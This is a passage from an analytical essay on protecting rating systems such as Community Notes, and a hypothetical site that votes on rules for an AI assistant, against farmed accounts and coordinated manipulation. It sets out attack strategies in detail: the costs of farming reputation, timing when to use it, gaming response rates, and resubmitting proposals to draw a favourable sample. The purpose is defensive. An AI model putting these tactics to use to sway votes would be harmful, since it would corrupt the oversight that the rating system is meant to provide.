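The drawback is that the system partly ignores honest newcomers' early ratings. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c), and that no method with the same guarantee can do fundamentally better in the worst case. A system can't distinguish an informed newcomer from a lucky guesser until both have rated many items, so it must limit both.

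With c = 1, preparing for 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100 only doubles log(n/c). But if an attacker can create unlimited accounts, the system has to ignore everyone, so the limiter still needs an entry price or identity check to keep the number down.

It also considers only the immediate effect of each rating. Resnick and Sami acknowledge that an attacker could cast a rating that does harm later, through its effect on other predictions. This is a serious gap for a bridging site, because the ratings an attacker casts to farm a rater position may do no harm to the proposals being rated but make a later "helpful" rating much more powerful.

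### DSybil and votes that add nothing

*DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) addresses a harder case, in which an attacker can create an unlimited number of accounts over time. The system recommends items such as news stories to one user and learns from that user which ones were good. It uses only positive votes.

Every account starts with no trust. If the accounts that voted for a story have enough trust between them, DSybil may recommend it. If no story has enough, DSybil picks one at random. When a randomly picked story turns out to be good, DSybil doubles the trust of everyone who voted for it and divides a small fixed amount among voters who had none. When any recommended story turns out to be bad, DSybil halves its voters' trust.

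If Alice likes a story that already had enough trust, nobody gains trust for having voted for it. This rule prevents attackers from earning trust by voting for stories that would have succeeded anyway. Yu and colleagues call such votes correct but "non-helpful". They show that if the system rewarded these votes, the number of bad recommendations could grow in proportion to the number of fake accounts voting on a story. With the rule, it grows only with the logarithm of that number, and they prove that no other method can do fundamentally better in this setting.

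Attackers can also deny honest voters credit for finding a good story by voting for it themselves to push it over the trust limit. Yu and colleagues call this a choking attack. They accept it because any rule that withholds trust from fake accounts that behave well will sometimes withhold it from real people too.

The guarantee also requires a few honest voters who share Alice's taste and have together voted for a large share of the good stories. Yu and colleagues checked this on a year of data from Digg, a news site where readers voted for stories. Even if only one user in 100 shared Alice's taste, five or fewer of those users were enough to cover 60% of the stories, because some people voted so often. In experiments with up to 10 billion fake voters on each story, about 12% of recommendations were bad. This fell to about 4% if Alice had used the system for a month before the attack.

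These results are impressive for news, but the mathematical limit would offer little comfort to the rules site. Let p be the share of proposals that are good, D the number of like-minded raters who cover a share f of them, and V the largest number of voters, real and fake, on any one proposal. The expected number of bad recommendations is at most:

((1 + 2p) / (p · f)) × D × log₂(4V), with the logarithm rounded up

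If half the proposals are good, five raters cover 60% of those, and no proposal has more than 100 voters, the worst attack could get at most 6.67 × 5 × 9 = 300 bad proposals accepted. The actual number would probably be much lower. Someone who reads 20 stories a day, or 7,300 a year, can tolerate 300 bad ones, but a company that adopts 50 rules a year can't tolerate that many bad rules. A limit on the total also gives no useful assurance about any single important rule.

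DSybil's rule about votes that add nothing is easier to adopt. The rules site could give no credit for rating a proposal whose result was already clear or that was always going to pass. It should be careful about rewarding the first raters, because attackers who can predict which proposals will be popular can rush to support them first.

### Does farming do enough good to make up for the attack?

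Reputation farming is arguably fairly harmless. To gain standing, ten accounts have to cast perhaps 1,000 sensible ratings, and every one of them helps a site that is short of ratings. If the attack never happens, the company has received free work. The influence limiter makes this argument provable, since it lets an account do harm only after it has done nearly as much good.

The proof counts errors on every item equally, but some proposals on the rules site matter much more than others. An account might earn its influence on 100 proposals about tone and formatting, then use it on one that stops the assistant from mentioning a drug's side effects. The totals could balance exactly even though users were much worse off. The company could reduce this problem by counting errors on high-stakes proposals more heavily, or by requiring accounts to earn separate standing for them. An attacker would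 then at least have to do useful work on proposals that matter.

Many of the ratings that accounts submit to farm reputation may not be useful. Software that predicts the majority view adds little by repeating it. Ratings made during a trial period are even less useful. Yu and colleagues point out that if a system ignores an account's first ten votes, a fake account can vote correctly ten times and then cheat, and the user gets no benefit from the correct votes. A minimum number of ratings does filter out careless and impatient people, but the site shouldn't treat those ratings as making up for later harm.

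Farmed ratings can also do damage before the attack. An account that pretends to be a restrictor will rate some proposals as restrictors do, whatever their merits, and these ratings affect the scores. The argument that farming is harmless is strongest when the site can measure each account's contribution, credits only real improvements, and limits harm on each important proposal separately, but few sites can do all three.

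### When betrayal pays

A reputation deters misuse only if losing it costs more than the attack brings in. Let G be the gain from an attack, V what the accounts are worth to the attacker afterwards, and q the chance that the site catches them and removes their standing. The attack pays if:

G > q · V

By the earlier estimates, ten accounts held for six months cost about $180 in phone service and $50 in ratings, so the firm could replace them for $230. If the site catches them half the time, the expected loss is $115, which won't deter a manufacturer that expects to make $100,000 from a rule. To deter it at the same detection rate, the ten accounts would have to be worth more than $200,000, or $20,000 each. Waiting periods and good ratings can't make a rater's account that valuable.

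A higher chance of detection doesn't change this much, because even certain detection would cost the firm only $230. It would help to make G smaller or uncertain, for instance by checking important results before they take effect, so that the accounts lose their standing and the rule doesn't pass either. Reputation penalties alone are better suited to petty abuse, such as when a member who values their own standing marks down a rival's proposals out of spite.

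An attacker with a farmed account mainly has to decide when to use its reputation, which has little value to them until they do. Waiting makes sense while another month of farming adds enough influence to justify the fees and risk. Once the account reaches a cap, or its old ratings fade as fast as it adds new ones, further farming adds no influence, though the attacker may still wait for an important proposal.

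When attackers might lose the reputation they have farmed, using it early becomes more tempting. If the company announced in October that it would reset all weights on 1 January, everyone with farmed accounts would have a reason to use them before then. The company would be wiser to make such a change without warning, or to check results adopted during the notice period more carefully.

An attacker can also cheat a little all the time. If the simple weight used above is calculated from an account's full history, an account that casts one bad rating for every 49 good ones keeps a weight of about 0.96 indefinitely. To the company, it would look like a reliable member with a few odd opinions. If the bad ratings all favoured the same manufacturer, that pattern would suggest manipulation, but an average over the whole record would hide it.

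### When nobody can say later who was right

All of these methods need some later judgment of which ratings were good. The influence limiter uses the rating that the user eventually gives the item, and DSybil uses the user's report of whether she liked the story after reading it. Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization has no outside source for this judgment, so it compares each rater with the agreement scores that all the raters together produced.

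A successful attack therefore corrupts the standard used to judge members. If farmed accounts get the manufacturer rule adopted, the honest members who opposed it look less reliable. Goyal and colleagues recognise that a coordinated group can shift the scores the model uses to measure everyone's reputation. The Oversight Board similarly says that agreement among Community Notes contributors is a sign of accuracy only if they are sufficiently diverse and independent.

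Even without an attack, reputation based on agreement can end up rewarding conformity. Goyal and colleagues answer that their model already removes disagreement along the main political line, so it doesn't punish people for being partisan. They add that if an expert spots an error others missed, the expert's ratings will gain weight once later ratings prove them right. This is plausible for factual questions if the truth comes out and other raters notice it, but questions of values may have no correct answer to discover.

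Suppose some members of the rules site care especially about how the assistant treats disabled users, a concern that has nothing to do with whether they want it restricted. On 80 of the 100 proposals in the earlier example, their ratings follow the agreement scores exactly. On the 20 that concern accessibility, they go the opposite way just as strongly. Their weight would be:

(7.2 − 1.8 + 2.2) / (9 + 2.2) ≈ 0.68

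The members' weight is lower than that of about 95% of raters in the Community Notes data, and lower than the 0.78 of the account that marked down ten good proposals on purpose. They could regain their weight by voting with the majority on accessibility, as a farmed account would have done from the start.

The company could base reputation on questions with known answers, such as whether a proposal describes an existing rule correctly. This would help it find careless raters and simple bots. But people who read carefully don't necessarily have better values, and an attacker can read carefully too. For proposals about values, it would be safer to use the test only to exclude careless accounts, and to give everyone who passes equal weight. Results would take longer, because the company would lose most of the time that earned weights save.

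The company can check the consequences of some proposals. For example, it can measure whether the assistant gives more wrong answers about medicines after a rule takes effect, and adjust the raters' weights accordingly. But no measurement will settle whether the assistant should give the best case on each side of a contested law, so if members earn weight for how they rate that proposal, they earn it by agreeing with other members.

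## Choosing who is asked to rate each item

On most rating sites, members choose what they rate, so ten farmed accounts can rate sensibly for a year and then all target the same proposal. Selvam and colleagues list this freedom among the conditions of their attack, since Community Notes doesn't assign notes to contributors. The Telegram campaign that the Columbia Journalism Review described also depended on it, because the channel's subscribers could all choose to rate the same note. Free choice helps patient attackers most. The firm that wants the manufacturer rule adopted can save all its dishonest ratings for that rule, which leaves almost no trace in its accounts' records.

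Population sampling means judging an item by ratings from people the system chose to ask, not from those who chose to rate it. Suppose the rules site has 10,000 members, 100 of them farmed accounts. In an open vote on the manufacturer rule, the firm could use all 100. If the company instead asks 50 members at random, about 60% of such samples will contain no farmed accounts, and only about one in 7,500 will contain five or more.

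The firm also no longer controls when its accounts can rate. A request could arrive in any week, so someone has to watch all 100 accounts continuously instead of leaving them idle until the firm needs them.

### X's population sample filter

X has added a form of population sampling to Community Notes without closing the open vote. Contributors can still rate any note they come across, but X also asks for ratings through notifications and a "Needs Your Help" feed. Selvam and colleagues describe a filter that uses these solicited ratings as a check:

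1. X calculates a note's agreement score from all its ratings, as before.
2. It recalculates the score from the solicited ratings alone.
3. If the gap between the two scores exceeds a set limit, X does not display the note as helpful.

In the supplement example, five farmed accounts that posed as restrictors created synthetic consensus in the open vote, raising the proposal's score to 0.41. Suppose the company also gets ratings from 50 randomly chosen members, 25 from each camp, and they split as the real members did. The solicited score is 0.16. The gap between the two scores is 0.25, so the company blocks the proposal.

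The limit is hard to set because a score based on 50 people is imprecise. If three quarters of each camp like a proposal, chance alone will put the solicited score more than 0.06 too low about one time in six, so a limit of 0.06 would block many good proposals. A limit of 0.12 would block only about one in 40, but it would let an attacker lift a proposal from 0.30 to 0.41 without setting off the filter. Most of the notes that are easy to move start only a little below the threshold, so the filter protects least where an attack needs the fewest accounts. Halving the uncertainty in the score takes four times as many solicited ratings.

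Selvam and colleagues expect that with 1% sampling, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts. This figure comes from their cost model, not from a measurement on X. Only about one farmed account in 100 would get a request to rate a given item, but the estimate also assumes that the attacker needs as many ratings in the sample as in the open vote.

The sample will often be easier to outweigh because it contains fewer honest ratings. In the open vote, 47 farmed accounts outweighed 50 restrictors. If the sample includes only five restrictors, five farmed answers are enough, and at a 1% sampling rate an attacker with 500 accounts can expect to have five of them sampled. The attacker therefore needs about 11 times as many accounts as in the open vote, rather than 100 times as many.

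Solicited ratings also don't always come from randomly chosen raters. According to *Needs Your Help ranking*, an older page of X's documentation, X sends notifications to randomly selected contributors, as often as each one's settings allow. The feed shows contributors up to ten posts, and they choose which notes to rate. X fills it with posts that it expects to attract attention and whose notes have few ratings and a fairly good score, possibly one close to the threshold. A few farmed accounts can shift the score of this kind of note. If X still chooses posts this way and counts ratings from the feed as solicited, an attacker may find the target in the feed without waiting for a notification. An operator that copies the filter should count only ratings from people it picked at random for that item.

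The filter can stop X from displaying a note, but it can't restore a good note that hostile raters have pushed below the threshold, as they did in the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. An attacker with enough accounts in the sample could use the filter to hide a good note by having them rate it down, which widens the gap between the two scores. The rules site could send a proposal for review whenever the two scores differ widely, including when the solicited raters like it much better than everyone else does.

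The public evidence on X's notes since the filter arrived does not isolate the filter's effect. In October 2026, the monitoring company NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the posts it had identified as spreading false claims about the US midterm elections carried no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. But notes can fail for many reasons besides the filter. In June, contributors wrote more than 50 notes on a false claim about vote counting in Los Angeles, and none appeared. Agents of Influence's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) attributes this to partisan disagreement and rules out a shortage of ratings. A random sample of those divided raters would have been divided too. A proper test of the filter would count the notes it blocked, check how many were sound, and measure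 how many simulated attacks got through.

### Who answers

Random requests don't produce random answers. Most honest members are busy, while an attacker has every reason to answer. Suppose honest members answer 5% of requests and farmed accounts answer all of them. If the company asks everyone on the rules site, it gets 495 answers from the 9,900 honest members and 100 from the farmed accounts. The farmed share rises from 1% to about 17%:

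100 / (495 + 100) ≈ 0.168

The same thing happens if the company asks members in random order and stops after 50 answers, which would take about 840 requests. The table shows how much depends on the honest response rate, assuming that farmed accounts always answer:

| Honest members who answer | Farmed share of answers | Chance of five or more farmed answers in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 0.013% |
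| 50% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 9% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 95% |

A low response rate can therefore cancel nearly all the protection that random selection seemed to give. X lets contributors reduce how often it notifies them, and an attacker can leave the notifications on. Social Media Today reported that about 70,000 of the more than 250,000 contributors Meta had admitted were taking part, or about 28%. That figure includes everyone who took part at all, so the share who would answer any one request is probably much lower.

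The company has to measure response rates and correct for them, so it has to record every request it sends as well as every answer it receives. One correction is to divide the weight of each answer by the account's past response rate. An answer from an honest member who responds to one request in 20 then counts 20 times as much as an answer from an account that responds to everything. In the example, the honest answers have a total weight of 9,900 and the farmed answers 100, so the farmed share falls back to 1%.

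A patient attacker can defeat this correction by ignoring 95% of ordinary requests and then answering every request about the manufacturer rule. Each farmed answer would also count 20 times, and the farmed share would return to 17%. The extra answers might not stand out, because the company would expect about 42 answers to 840 requests and get about 50, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

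Following up with people who didn't answer is harder to game. The company could pick 50 of them at random, phone them and pay them for their time. If every farmed account has already answered, this group contains none. If the group dislikes a proposal that the original sample liked, the company has a good reason not to adopt it yet. An attacker could keep farmed accounts silent in the hope of getting calls, but most of the accounts wouldn't get one, and the silent accounts would have no influence on the original sample's result.

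Removing everyone who rarely answers would be a mistake. If the company removed members after 20 unanswered requests in a row, it would lose about 36% of honest members with a 5% response rate and none of the farmed accounts that always answer.

### Hard items and careless ratings

Honest people are especially likely to skip items that take work to judge. In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) studied 2,250 posts about vaccines on which contributors had proposed Community Notes. In an online survey of 382 people, they randomly assigned each post to two participants and asked how hard its claim would be to fact-check. The posts judged hardest got a visible note 5.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those judged easiest.

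Contributors wrote about as many notes on hard-to-check claims as on easy ones, but fewer people rated the notes on hard claims. A post's best-supported note received nearly 25 fewer ratings for the hardest claims than for the easiest. "Helpful" ratings fell clearly, but "not helpful" ratings did not fall by a statistically significant amount, so raters seem to have avoided hard claims rather than objected to the notes. Claims that were both hard to check and believable did worst, with notes on only 4.6% of posts.

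Wack and colleagues interpret this as an unwillingness to make the effort. That is plausible, but some raters may sensibly skip a note about vaccine statistics because they don't understand it. Notes on harder claims also contained fewer links to sources, which may have put some raters off. The study covers only one subject and relies on outsiders' impressions of difficulty. Whatever the reason, hard items get few honest ratings, so a small group of farmed accounts could sway the result.

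Asking people at random doesn't fully solve this, because they can skip a request as easily as a note. If only 3% of honest members answer a request about a technical proposal, instead of 5%, the farmed share of answers rises from 17% to 25%.

If members have to answer, some will click anything to finish. Suppose one camp likes a proposal that 20 restrictors would all dislike if they read it. An attacker needs 19 farmed accounts to get it through, but only seven if six of the restrictors click "helpful" without reading. The company can reduce careless answers by offering an "I can't judge this" button, treating those responses as missing, and asking someone else. It should also record how often members use the button, since a proposal that most of them can't judge needs a clearer explanation before anyone votes.

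Even careful people disagree a lot, so a sample can't be tiny. In the vaccine survey, agreement between two people on how believable the same post was measured only 0.10, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. A standard formula gives a reliability of about 0.19 for the average of two such people's ratings and 0.85 for the average of 50. People may agree more or less about proposals on the rules site than about vaccine posts, but the company can make the same calculation from its own data.

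### Ways to choose the raters

The company could invite members at random and keep open rating, as X does. It could also require members to rate items it assigns them, or use stratified sampling, which draws set numbers of people from different groups. For a citizen panel, the company picks people at random from the general public, pays them, and gives them time and information to consider a proposal.

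| Method | Speed | Cost | Representativeness | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random invitation with open rating kept | Hours or days | Low per item | Depends on who answers | Farmed accounts answer more often |
| Compulsory assignment | Fast if members log in often | Members' time, and some will leave | Good for members who stay | Careless answers |
| Stratified sample | As slow as the slowest group | More requests to small groups | Balanced on the chosen traits | Attackers can pose as members of a small group |
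| Citizen panel | Weeks | High | Best for the wider public, if enough people accept | Few people, who depend on the briefing |

Speed matters much more for Community Notes than for the rules site, where a proposed rule for an AI assistant can usually wait a week. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports that the median delay between a misleading post and a helpful note was more than 15 hours, although most people see a post in its first few hours. Any check that delays good notes further means more people see misleading posts without them.

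An operator can also send only a limited number of requests. The counts in R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* imply that people and AI writers together produced about 425,000 notes in seven months. Getting 50 solicited ratings on each note would take about 21 million answers, which would require 425 million requests if people answered 5% of them. An operator should therefore save its requests for items that are about to pass or have just lost their status.

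Random invitation is the easiest method to add to an existing site, but attackers can resubmit an item to get a new sample of raters. If 20% of honest members answer, the firm has a 9% chance of having five or more farmed answers among 50 (see the table above). If it rewords its proposal and submits it ten times, it has about a 61% chance of getting such a sample at least once. The company should limit resubmissions or combine the answers from every version.

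Compulsory assignment stops farmed accounts from gaining an advantage by answering more often than honest members. The company might require each member to rate one assigned proposal for every five they choose. Farmed accounts would comply, but some honest members would leave, so the requirement has to stay light.

Stratified sampling can guarantee that both camps are in the sample, but it's risky to define the camps by rater position. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 members appear to be restrictors and all 100 farmed accounts are among them. If the company draws 25 people from that group, an average of 2.5 will be farmed, compared with 0.5 in a simple random sample of 50 from the whole site. It would be safer to use traits that an attacker can't easily choose, such as the month an account joined. Stratifying by join month would also limit the influence of accounts created together.

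All three methods fail if attackers control enough of the pool. If 1,000 of the 10,000 members are farmed accounts, a random sample of 50 contains five or more of them 57% of the time. If every farmed account responds but only 5% of honest members do, five farmed accounts in a sample would supply about 69% of the answers. By the earlier estimate, holding 1,000 accounts for six months costs $18,000, which many firms could afford.

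A citizen panel avoids this problem because farmed accounts can't join it. The company would need to recruit from a source that its members don't control, such as a list of postal addresses, and meet the people it selects. Panels of ordinary people can make good judgments. Wack and colleagues cite an experiment in which politically balanced groups of as few as twelve laypeople assessed news headlines about as accurately as professional fact-checkers. That experiment tested judgments of fact, so it is weaker evidence about whether a panel would choose good rules.

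A panel is better at exposing large frauds than small ones. In a panel of 50 people, a support figure near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If the site shows half of all restrictors supporting the supplement proposal but hardly any restrictors on the panel support it, something is probably wrong. If the site shows 74% support for a rule and the panel shows 66%, the company can learn very little from the difference.

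People who accept an invitation to a panel may also differ from those who decline. An attacker, such as a supplement company, could also try to influence the experts who write the briefing instead of the people who read it. Both camps should be able to check the briefing in advance, and the company running the panel should keep the members' names private until they have voted, to make bribery harder. This process is too expensive for routine proposals but could be worth it before a major change to an AI system's rules.

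### Experts and small groups

Sampling can also leave out the people who know or care most about an item. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 members have a rare disease, and a proposal would stop the assistant from discussing an unusual treatment for it. A random sample of 50 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. The other members may approve the proposal because they don't know what it would do. In an open vote, all 20 could rate it and explain their objections.

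The company can use the knowledge of people who choose to rate an item without letting them decide the result. They can still use open ratings to put forward proposals or flag them for review. If several patients object, the company can show their reasons to the people it samples, ask a larger sample, or consult a specialist. Attackers can raise false flags too, but these only delay a decision instead of changing the rule, as a false approval would. The company should still limit how many flags each account can raise, because every extra sample uses up requests that honest members might have answered about other items.

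This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because the patients can make sure that others hear them and still lose to people who read their reasons and don't care. A bridging score gives them little protection, since they may not form a separate camp on the main line of disagreement. For proposals that mainly affect a small group, the company could reserve places in the sample for people who can show they belong to that group. The check would have to be strong enough to keep attackers out and would mean asking patients for private medical information, so joining should be voluntary.

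The filter can also flag honest votes from experts. If 40 pharmacists notice that a proposal would make the assistant give dangerous advice about drug interactions, they may all rate it "not helpful" on the same day, while a random sample of members thinks it sounds sensible. The gap between the open and solicited scores would look just like an attack. When the scores disagree, the company therefore shouldn't automatically trust the sample. It should read the reasons people gave and check the facts in them before deciding which score to believe.

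## Detecting slow coordination and reversing its effects

Some farmed accounts will get past entry rules, weights and random samples. The company behind the rules site has to find them by searching its records for accounts that act together, then undo what they did.

### Which records to keep and how far back to look

The company should save every rating with its exact time, including ratings that members later change or delete. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) warn in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that their copy of the public data may lack notes and ratings that contributors had removed or edited. A company that stores only current ratings has the same gap in its evidence.

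The company running the rating system should save each proposal's scores and status changes, the version of the scoring code that produced them, and every request it sent to raters. Sign-up details, payments and logins are the best evidence that one person runs several accounts. They are also the most dangerous records to leak, so the company should delete them sooner than other records and let few people see them.

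Rating histories need to go back a long way. The XZ attacker did nearly 28 months of useful work before adding the backdoor, and a log that covered only the past year would have missed more than half of it. The company should run the same tests over a day, a month and the whole life of each account, because a sleeper account may contribute only a single rating to an attack, in the latest month.

Each of the patterns worth testing has an innocent explanation:

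| Pattern | What to compare it with | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts keep rating the same items | Other members who rate those subjects | A shared interest or profession |
| Accounts from opposite camps agree on items that divide their camps | What each account's rater position predicts | Independent-minded members |
| The same raters keep supporting one writer | Support for similar writers | The writer is good |
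| Accounts that joined together rate together | Other accounts from the same month | A news story brought them in |
| The same accounts keep deciding close results | Other members who rate as often | They look for close votes |

The second pattern is the most specific to synthetic consensus.

### Correlated-rater detection

X looks for groups of contributors whose ratings match more often than independent raters' would. Selvam and colleagues call this correlated-rater detection. When X finds such a group, it may drop the group's ratings, or recalculate the scores without them and look for notes whose scores change a lot.

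X later extended the check to coordination between note writers and raters. Social Media Today quotes X as saying that the algorithm "automatically prevents those ratings from contributing to notes achieving helpful status". Social Media Today takes this to mean that X counts the whole group as one user, but X doesn't say so in the quoted statement. X also mentions only ratings that help a note appear, so it's unclear what it does about groups that use ratings to hide notes.

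A group becomes easier to find each time its owner reuses it. Suppose the rules site has had 2,000 proposals, and each of its 10,000 members has rated 100 of them at random. Any two members will have rated about five of the same proposals. If ten farmed accounts all rate one target, each pair will have about six in common, which is ordinary. If they all rate the same 20 targets, each pair will have about 23 in common. The site has about 50 million pairs of members, and chance alone would give only one or two of those pairs 20 or more proposals in common.

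Comparing whole groups can expose reuse sooner than comparing pairs. If the ten accounts share just five targets, each pair has nine or ten proposals in common, and more than a million pairs of honest members have at least ten. But the probability that a given honest member has rated all five targets is less than one in three million, so ten such members on one site would be very hard to explain by chance.

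Accounts that act together only once leave no repeated pattern to find, so the company has to rely on other evidence, such as shared payment details, a gap between open and solicited scores, or a report from someone who received an offer for their account.

Real members don't choose at random either, so the company can't use the figures above as its baseline. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that raters keep returning to notes on the same people's posts. Their fitted curves imply that someone with 500 ratings has rated notes on posts by about 234 authors, compared with about 359 if the authors were shuffled. Two strangers who follow the same politicians will therefore rate many of the same notes. A fair test compares suspects with other people who rate notes on the same subjects.

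### Most flagged accounts will be honest

Even a very accurate test will mostly flag honest people if farmed accounts are rare. Suppose a site has 400,000 raters, including 400 farmed accounts, and its test catches 95% of farmed accounts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones:

Farmed accounts flagged: 0.95 × 400 = 380

Honest accounts flagged: 0.01 × 399,600 = 3,996

Share of flagged accounts that are farmed: 380 / 4,376 ≈ 8.7%

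If the site automatically banned every flagged account, it would lose more than ten honest members for each farmed account. Many of those members would probably belong to small, close-knit groups, because people who share unusual interests tend to rate the same things.

Reducing the weight of flagged accounts is gentler but affects the same people. At half weight, the attacker keeps the influence of 190 ordinary accounts, and honest members together lose the influence of 1,998 accounts. Setting flagged ratings aside on one disputed proposal while someone checks them is easier to justify, because an honest member then loses a single vote for a few days.

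At 15 minutes each, checking all 4,376 accounts by hand would take one person about seven months. A second test can shorten the list. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, it leaves 361 farmed accounts and about 40 honest ones. But the two tests' mistakes will probably be related, because the habits that made an honest member look suspicious once can do so again. If the second test wrongly flags 20% of the honest members on the list, 799 of them remain and only 31% of the remaining accounts are farmed.

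The company will do better by starting from a suspicious result. Suppose a proposal passed narrowly with 60 raters, ten of them farmed. The original test would flag nine or ten farmed accounts and, on average, 0.5 honest ones, so about 95% of the flagged accounts would be farmed. The test's accuracy hasn't changed, but farmed accounts now make up a sixth of those it examines instead of a thousandth. The company can find proposals worth checking by removing each one's most influential ratings, as described earlier, and seeing which proposals would then fail.

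Even if all 60 raters are honest, there is about a 45% chance that the test flags at least one of them, so a single flag on a close result is very weak evidence that a rater is dishonest.

A real site also has to measure its own error rates. It can run planted accounts in a copy of the system to see how many the test catches, and thoroughly investigate a random sample of flagged accounts to see how many are honest. In its opinion *Community Notes*, the Oversight Board recommends that Meta's testing before each launch cover coordinated disinformation campaigns and gaming of the system. Such testing measures protection only against the kinds of attack the testers think of.

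### When a few raters affect many results

X also recalculates each note's agreement score without the most active 0.1% of raters, which doesn't require identifying anyone as dishonest. If the new score is too low, the note must gather more ratings before it can appear. Selvam and colleagues expect this check to become more useful as an attacker reuses accounts, because heavy use pushes those accounts into the excluded group. It does little about accounts that rate rarely.

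Nudo and colleagues show how much very active raters can matter. In the complete public data from January 2021 to December 2025, which contain about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people, about 20% of raters cast 80% of the ratings. In a sample of notes on posts by Republican and Democratic accounts, the most active tenth of raters also split most sharply into two political camps.

They then reran X's published code without the most active raters. Removing ten people caused 4,587 of 152,565 visible notes (about 3%) to lose their status, and changed the status of 7,768 notes that had been rated not helpful. They also tried removing 10,000 people, which is about 0.8% of raters, not the 0.007% printed in the paper. The overlap between the old and new sets of "not helpful" notes, measured as the number of notes in both sets divided by the number in either, then fell to 69%.

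These figures exaggerate what would happen on X, because Nudo and colleagues lifted X's two-week status locks. The most active raters also supply a very large number of ratings, so learning whether the results depend on who these people are or just on how much they contribute would require a comparison with removing the same number of ratings at random.

The study doesn't show that the ten most active raters did anything wrong. They may be obsessive partisans, or volunteers who do a great deal of useful work. X's rule handles this uncertainty fairly well, because it leaves their ratings in the main score and requires more evidence only when a note depends on them. But it delays some good notes, especially on subjects that few other people rate.

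### Why unstable results are weak evidence

Notes displayed on X often disappear even without any known attack. Chuai and colleagues followed 437,396 notes from late 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of them, and 13,202 of those (30.2%) later disappeared. Notes about health or politics were more likely to disappear than others, as were notes on posts by people with many followers.

Chuai and colleagues counted each note's ratings in 15-minute intervals for four hours before and after it appeared. The number of ratings jumped by 39.3% on average at that point. The jump was 89.5% for notes that later disappeared and 17.3% for notes that stayed up. Most of the new ratings were favourable, but people who had usually disagreed with the note's writer became more negative. Those people cast only 7.9% of the ratings in the eight-hour window.

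Chuai and colleagues then reran the scoring without these opponents' ratings. Scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared, and the researchers concluded that ideological or strategic rating explained the disappearances more than poor quality did. Polarised rating clearly contributes. But a bridging system is supposed to lower a note's score when people from the other side reject it, so removing their ratings will usually raise the score whether their objections are fair or not. Chuai and colleagues also inferred who usually disagreed with whom from nearly all the ratings in their data, including the ones they were trying to explain.

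Chance can make results unstable too. Under the simplified scoring rule used earlier, a proposal that 71% of each camp likes has a true score of 0.37, below the 0.40 needed to pass. It still has about a 27% chance of passing by luck after 50 ratings, and about a 6% chance after 500. A site that displays proposals as soon as they pass will therefore display some that it correctly removes after more ratings. In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, the algorithm also made many mistakes when every rater was honest.

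Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation. A sudden reversal is a good reason to check who cast the last ratings, but the company would need further evidence to call it an attack, such as signs that those accounts had acted together before or shared a payment card.

### Organised members and controlled accounts

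Sometimes coordination is obvious but the people involved are real. The Telegram channel discussed in the Columbia Journalism Review article *Get Noted* (2025) asked its followers to rate a note unhelpful after the note corrected a claim that Jacqueline Kennedy used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. *Get Noted* reports at least 20 more such requests by that channel and another one. The followers who responded were presumably separate people who chose to take part. In the UK election case, by contrast, Indicator could not establish who ran the five accounts.

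There is a good case for acting on behaviour alone. Bridging assumes that raters judge for themselves, but 40 people who follow one person's instructions contribute something closer to a single judgment. They affect the score in the same way whether they are real followers or fake accounts. Finding proof of common control can also take months, during which the manufacturer rule would remain in force on the rules site.

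But people often organise for good reasons. Forty members of a patients' association might discuss a proposal about their medicine, agree that it is dangerous and all rate it not helpful that evening. Each has formed an opinion, and without organising, most of them might never have heard of the proposal. If the company counted them as one person, it would give little weight to the members who understood the issue best. Opponents could get the group's votes discarded just by pointing out that its members agree with one another. A rule against coordinated behaviour would probably catch such groups more often than farmed accounts, because honest groups have no reason to hide their coordination.

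The company can resolve much of this by requiring different evidence for different actions. Similar behaviour between accounts should be enough to postpone a result and ask a random sample of members about it. This delays the patients' result by a week, and nobody has to accuse them of anything. Banning an account or permanently removing its ratings should require evidence that someone else controls it.

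The definition of "control" has to include secret payment. A manufacturer that pays 40 real members to follow its instructions controls their ratings as fully as if it had created 40 fake accounts, but every identity check will show 40 different people. The site's rules should therefore prohibit undisclosed payment for ratings and explicitly allow members to discuss proposals and campaign for them.

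### Who benefits from public data

Almost everything outsiders know about manipulation of Community Notes comes from data that X chose to publish. X invites anyone to audit the code and data, analyse them or suggest improvements, and researchers have done all three. For example, Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026) built monthly networks of contributors' interactions from the first four years of notes and released a cleaned dataset with their code.

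The same data help attackers. Anyone can run the scoring model, learn where it places different raters and estimate how close a note is to the threshold. X has also published the code for the defences it added after the work by Selvam and colleagues. The 48-hour delay stops attackers from seeing ratings as they arrive, but they can still see the long histories that are most useful for planning.

Secrecy would only partly protect the rules site. An attacker could still learn a lot by watching which proposals pass, and the company's employees would know the rest. Outsiders would have to take the company's word that nobody, including the company itself, was manipulating the results. The Oversight Board was in roughly this position with Meta, which planned to publish data comparable to X's but had so far given the Board only some overall figures, most of them confidential.

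Publishing later is a more promising compromise for a site that can wait. The company could release the ratings on each proposal after locking the result, under pseudonyms that stay the same over time. An attacker could then no longer use the ratings to adjust before a vote ended, and auditors would wait only a few extra weeks for the data. X has less room to delay because its notes lose value quickly.

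Finding reused accounts requires lasting pseudonyms, but these create a privacy risk because a long list of someone's ratings may be enough to identify them. Public data can show that ten accounts rate together, but not whether the same person or group controls them. The login records that might show this aren't public, but the company could let independent researchers examine them on its premises, under a confidentiality agreement, when a serious dispute arises.

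### Undoing an attack

Once the company has good evidence against a group of accounts, it should save a copy of the current data and stop any affected proposal from taking effect. Then it can work through the damage:

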